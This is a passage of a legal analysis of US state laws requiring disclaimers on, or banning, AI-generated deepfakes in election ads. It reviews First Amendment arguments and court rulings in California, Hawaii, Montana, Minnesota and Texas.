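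How much this argument threatens a state's law depends on the test a judge applies. Courts have usually been lenient when a law makes a business disclose facts about what it sells. The Supreme Court made that leniency less certain in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centers to make disclosures about their services. The Institute for Law & AI, a separate organization, explains that a disclosure rule's chances in court can now vary widely with the test applied. But its analysis concerns commercial speech, and campaign ads are political speech, so defenders of AI disclaimers rely mainly on a separate line of cases about elections.

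The most important of those cases is *Citizens United*. The group Citizens United had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television. Two of the ads lasted only ten seconds. Federal law required each ad to include a spoken statement that the group was responsible for its content. At 2.5 words a second, the statement takes about four seconds, or 40 percent of a ten-second ad.

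Eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement. They applied exacting scrutiny, under which a requirement must be substantially related to an important government interest. This test is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. The Court found that disclaimers help voters make informed choices and do not prevent anyone from speaking.

Both sides of the AI debate cite this decision. Smith and Lawkowski quote its warning against laws that force speakers to "retain a campaign finance attorney" before discussing political issues. They do not address the part that upheld disclaimers, even though it is the most obvious precedent against them.

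Campaign Legal Center cites the case to support voters' interest in information. It argues that an AI label makes sponsors "stand by" their use of AI and prompts viewers to be skeptical of what they see. In June 2025 it told the court that no judge had treated an informational disclaimer on election ads as compelled speech that must pass strict scrutiny. Its examples included *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), in which a federal appeals court upheld a Rhode Island rule requiring groups to name their five largest donors in their ads.

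### Who paid and what is fake

*Citizens United*, *No on E* and *Gaspee* all concerned notices about who was behind an ad. A notice that the content is manipulated may be legally different. Sponsors know who they are, and naming who paid for an ad doesn't indicate whether it is honest. The requirement to name the sponsor also applies to both flattering and hostile ads.

Someone has to examine an ad's content to decide whether the law requires an AI notice. The notice also comments on the ad's message. Washington's notice, "This video has been manipulated," can sound like a confession of dishonesty. A judge who thinks the notice forces speakers to disparage their own ads has a reason to apply strict scrutiny.

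Campaign Legal Center argues that fabricated media can "misrepresent who is speaking and what is being said." This is a good answer when a fake video puts words in a candidate's mouth, because viewers are mistaken about the source of those words and a disclaimer corrects that mistake, much as a sponsorship notice does. The comparison to sponsorship notices is much weaker for an AI narrator or a computer-generated crowd, because voters have not mistaken anyone for the speaker.

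The wording of the notice matters too. California's AB 2355 notice describes only how the ad was made, so it is easier to defend as a neutral fact. But viewers can't learn from it which part is fake or whether the event happened. Michigan requires a notice that the media show "speech or conduct that did not occur." Voters would learn much more from that, but a speaker would find it harder to accept. The statement is at least true if the state applies the law only to fabricated events.

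### Do labels help voters?

Some critics of AI disclaimers argue that labels make truthful ads look false. At a hearing on an Illinois bill, a witness named Ragan said that labeling uses of AI "sends a message that this content is not trustworthy," according to Cities 92.9, a local news outlet. The Institute does not make this argument in either of its federal filings.

McIsaac warned in *R Street Institute Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin* that voters who get used to disclaimers may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. The law would not cover most political speech, so false claims could seem more credible because they have no label. The concern is reasonable because most of the AI ads counted in the 2026 cycle carried no disclosure, though some may not have needed one.

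Opponents of labels often cite "In Disclaimers We Trust," an October 2024 study by Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. It examined how well state-required AI disclaimers in political ads work. R Street Institute's *Testimony for the Virginia House Privileges and Elections Committee* and McIsaac's *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513* both cite it. According to ALEC, a membership group of mostly conservative state legislators, the study found that mandatory disclaimers had counterproductive effects and might not reliably increase trust in political communication.

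ALEC and R Street both argue against these mandates. Greater trust is an odd goal for a warning label, since a label that makes viewers trust a fabricated video less has worked. Opponents need evidence that labels also reduce trust in harmless ads, or that they fail to correct what viewers believe about the person in a fake one. Such evidence would count heavily against a law like North Dakota's, which can require a label on ads that mislead nobody, but less against Indiana's, which covers only materially inaccurate media that viewers would not recognize as altered.

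Indiana's law also provides an example of a campaign adding a label. In the 2024 race for governor, Mike Braun's campaign ran an ad showing his opponent at a podium while her supporters held signs digitally altered to read "NO GAS STOVES!" The ad had no disclaimer, but the campaign replaced it with a labeled version after reporters asked about it. Campaign Legal Center counts this as a success for the law, and the campaign boasted of complying. Braun kept his message on the air, which he could not have done under a ban that covered the ad. But some voters had already seen the unlabeled version, and the change depended on reporters noticing the fake.

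It also depended on a sponsor whom reporters could find. In 2023, weeks before Chicago's mayoral election, someone anonymously posted a fake recording in which candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off killings by the police. Thousands of people played it before it disappeared. Illinois had no election deepfake law, but a disclaimer law probably wouldn't have made an anonymous forger label the recording.

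## Have courts accepted the same objections?

Federal trial judges have accepted several of these objections. In California and Hawaii, judges struck down election deepfake laws under the First Amendment. Both found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, and that a test based on possible harm to a candidate was too vague. In September 2026, a Montana judge found the state's law likely unconstitutional. But one trial judge's decision doesn't bind another, and as of August 2026 no appeals court had ruled on the First Amendment arguments. Minnesota's ban is still in force because the people who sought an early injunction lost on procedural grounds.

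| Law | Kind | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban with exceptions for some labeled media | Permanent injunction for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | First Amendment; vagueness |
| California AB 2655 | Duty on large platforms to block deepfakes | Permanent injunction, August 2025; state has appealed | Section 230, a federal law on platform liability |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Disclaimer law | Held unconstitutional, January 2026 | First Amendment; vagueness |
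| Montana SB 25 | Disclaimer law | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs, September 2026 | Likely First Amendment violation |
| Minnesota section 609.771 | Ban | Preliminary injunction denied; appeals court agreed, February 2026 | Standing and delay |

### The Institute's part in the cases

Other organizations brought the cases in which judges have ruled on the speech arguments. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a public interest law firm unrelated to the Institute for Free Speech, represents the challengers in Montana and one of the three plaintiffs in California. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, represented the satirical site the Babylon Bee in California and Hawaii.

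The California opinion on AB 2839 names two groups that filed supporting briefs, EPIC and the internet trade association NetChoice. It doesn't name the Institute, but the list is incomplete, since Campaign Legal Center also filed a brief. The opinion doesn't cite the Institute's comments to either federal agency, so nothing suggests the judge took the points they agree on from the Institute.

It is less clear whether the Institute filed a brief in the appeal over AB 2655. Cahill (2026), the law firm for Elon Musk's company X Corp., counts eleven outside briefs on the challengers' side, but the count alone doesn't identify who filed them. Cohn (2026) wrote one of them for FIRE and TechFreedom, a technology policy group.

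### California's ban on deceptive election media

In July 2024 the commentator Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and in September he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined the case.

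AB 2839 banned realistic fake audio or video of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such media could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Satirists could publish deepfakes if they added a notice that the media had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody," and candidates could publish labeled deepfakes of themselves.

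Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025. Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, accepted every main objection the plaintiffs raised. The law singled out speech about candidates and elections, and it gave candidates and broadcasters more freedom than ordinary speakers. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. Both sides agreed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny.

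California compared deepfakes to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez answered that AB 2839 punished speech that was only likely to cause harm, and let people sue even if they hadn't been harmed. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. EPIC's comparisons to older laws didn't help the state either, because EPIC conceded in its brief that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly," and Mendez quoted the concession.

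The state did establish that it had a compelling interest. Mendez accepted research showing that political deepfakes can confuse voters and lead some to stay home, and he cited the fake Biden robocall as a real example. The law failed because California hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Public figures could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive:

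- A law could cover only demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote.
- A law could require that the speech actually interfere with voters, coerce them or intimidate them.
- A law could let only candidates who were actually harmed by unprotected false speech sue.

The experts disagreed about whether rebuttals work against deepfakes. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because the state had the burden of proof. The evidence he cited shows that people can check facts on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that a correction will reach voters in the last days of a campaign.

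Mendez's ruling on vagueness comes closest to the Institute's complaint about the word "damaging." He imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's base and alienate everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. At oral argument, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal.

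Mendez held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid in all its applications, even those that reach only unprotected speech, so he did not need a separate overbreadth analysis. He added that AB 2839's unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones.

### Compelled labels in the California ruling

California argued that the satire notice was like the disclosures in campaign finance law, which face an easier test than strict scrutiny. Mendez rejected the comparison and held, relying partly on *NIFLA*, the pregnancy center case, that strict scrutiny applies even to a requirement to state facts, if the speech isn't commercial. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke." The notice also had to be so large that it would fill the whole screen in many videos.

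This part of the ruling gives opponents of disclaimer laws only limited help, because the notice was unusually large and the plaintiffs were satirists, whose work depends on not announcing the joke. California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez answered that the remaining rule would still single out satire while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled. That objection would not apply to a law that required a modest notice on all deceptive media, although on his reasoning such a law would still face strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs did not challenge AB 2355, which requires an eight-word notice.

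The injunction protects only the three plaintiffs from state officials' enforcement of AB 2839. NCSL counts the law as blocked, but other speakers have no order protecting them, though they can rely on Mendez's reasoning.

### The platform law and the Ninth Circuit

AB 2655 applied to large online platforms rather than the people who make deepfakes. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that the law would have required platforms to block deceptive media about candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that they would also have had to remove fakes that users had flagged close to an election. Mendez struck down the law in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

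A ruling under Section 230 is not evidence for or against the Institute's objections, because it concerns Congress's power to override state law and does not protect the person who made the video.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers responded in March. X relied mainly on Section 230, while Kohls, the Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble also raised the First Amendment. They told the court that California had never proved that the targeted content "has ever deceived a single voter." The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision as of August 2026.

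The Ninth Circuit could uphold the injunction under Section 230 without discussing free speech. If it rules on the First Amendment question, its decision will also matter in Hawaii and Montana, which are in the same circuit as California.

### Hawaii's disclaimer law

Hawaii's Act 191 allowed deepfakes with a label, so the ruling against it is a greater threat to the disclaimer laws that most states have chosen. The law prohibited distributing a realistic fake in an ad with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from early February of each election year until the general election. A sponsor could avoid liability by including a disclaimer, according to *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

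The disclaimer was burdensome. A video had to show it throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an audio ad had to include it at the beginning and the end. If the sponsor had altered existing footage, the ad also had to direct people to the original.

The Babylon Bee challenged Act 191, and Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional in January 2026. Park found that the law "discriminates based on content and speaker," The Washington Times (2026) reported. Like Mendez, Park refused to treat the law as a defamation or fraud law, because it punished the mere risk of harm.

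Hawaii didn't deny that less restrictive alternatives existed, arguing only that they would be less effective. But its expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognize political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching them would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency." Hawaii also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and it gave no evidence that existing laws were insufficient.

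On vagueness, Park found that speakers would have to estimate how likely an ad was to harm a candidate or change votes. Officials would then make their own estimate and could skew it against speakers they disliked. The Institute for Free Speech had objected to the same kind of guesswork, but Park also linked it to selective enforcement.

If other judges adopt Park's reasoning about alternatives, they will uphold very few disclaimer laws, because a state can always spend more on voter education. A better-prepared state might mount a stronger defense than Hawaii, whose legislative record did not show that lawmakers had considered any alternative. Act 191's open-ended test of risk was also easier to challenge than Indiana's reasonable-person test.

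### Montana's mailers

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on certain AI-generated depictions of a candidate or party during the 60 days before an election. The requirement applies if the sponsor intends to injure the subject's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter.

Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In the 2026 primary season, the committee mailed voters AI-altered pictures to criticize legislators' votes. Some showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a reference to a vote to raise the gas tax, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

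Opponents filed three complaints with the state's commissioner of political practices, and Bartel sued in May. One critic, state senator Janet Ellis, objected that the mailers "started with a real image of the candidates," according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026).

The state argued that the pictures were plainly satire, which SB 25 exempts, so Bartel had nothing to fear and no right to sue. But the complaints were still open on August 20, the day before the hearing, when Commissioner Christopher Gallus declared that the "humorous or outlandish images" qualified as satire and said he would dismiss all three. In *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling on the merits.

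The concession shows that an exemption for satire can protect a speaker. But it came months after the complaints and after the primary, which supports critics' fear that an investigation can itself discourage speech.

Bartel's lawyers told the court in their *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) that only courts in California and Hawaii had ruled on whether states may prohibit political deepfakes. They cited the Hawaii decision to argue that Montana's law, SB 25, was overbroad, but said it should fail even without an overbreadth analysis because it discriminated by content and viewpoint. SB 25 requires a label on an AI picture intended to damage a candidate's reputation but not on one that flatters the candidate. The lawyers said the state had not defended that difference.

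Montana relied on *Citizens United* to defend the label itself. Bartel's lawyers replied that naming an ad's sponsor lets voters "follow the money," whereas this label comments on the ad's content. Bartel would tell voters that a senator had voted to raise the gas tax, then have to add that the ad depicted conduct that only falsely appeared to be truthful. The ad's claim was about the vote and the picture only illustrated it, so a reader could easily take the label as a retraction of the claim.

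Both sides agreed that fair elections are a compelling interest. The state pointed to the Biden robocall, but New Hampshire had charged the alleged organizer with felony voter suppression. Monforton and Schulman noted that Montana also has a law against interfering with voters.

In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's deepfake law likely violates the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as a law on negative political ads. The ruling is preliminary, so Montana can still defend the law. The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, so other sponsors still had to label their ads before the November election or risk a complaint.

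### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law has survived two lawsuits so far without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. Kohls also sued there, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video from Musk's account without a label. A trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed on February 9, 2026.

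The appeals court held that Kohls lacked standing to sue because the law did not threaten him enough. Minnesota defines a deepfake as media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls had labeled his video a parody, so the court did not consider it a deepfake. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's refusal to "dispense guidance" on constitutional questions it didn't need to decide.

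Under this reading, Minnesota's ban is narrower than its text suggests. The law has no exception for labeled media, but a label that makes the fabrication obvious may take a video outside the definition. Mendez had viewed the same Harris video differently, finding that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing and that AB 2839 would cover it unless it carried the notice the law prescribed.

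The Liberty Justice Center (2026), another legal group, urged the Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, warning that prosecutors might read the statute more broadly than the judges had. That risk is real because state courts have the final word on what a state law means. The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

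Minnesota also lost expert evidence early in the proceedings. It had submitted a declaration from Professor Jeff Hancock that free speech could not adequately counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT, and the declaration cited a journal article that didn't exist. The judge excluded it. The mistake is little evidence about whether rebuttal works, but the exclusion left the state with one fewer expert on that question, which was decisive in California and Hawaii.

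X's suit has also stalled. In July 2025 the court paused the company's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim. FindLaw attributes the dismissal to a lack of standing, so the decision doesn't contradict Mendez's ruling that Section 230 overrode California's platform law. X amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss that version too, arguing that the company still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

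### Texas

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down the state's "true source" provision in 2024. It did not strike down the deepfake ban, a separate provision in the same section of the Election Code, and the ban still stood in August 2026.

Because the two provisions share wording on intent, anyone charged under the deepfake ban would probably cite the 2024 decision. Prosecutors could reply that the ban is much narrower, since it covers only fabricated video shortly before an election.
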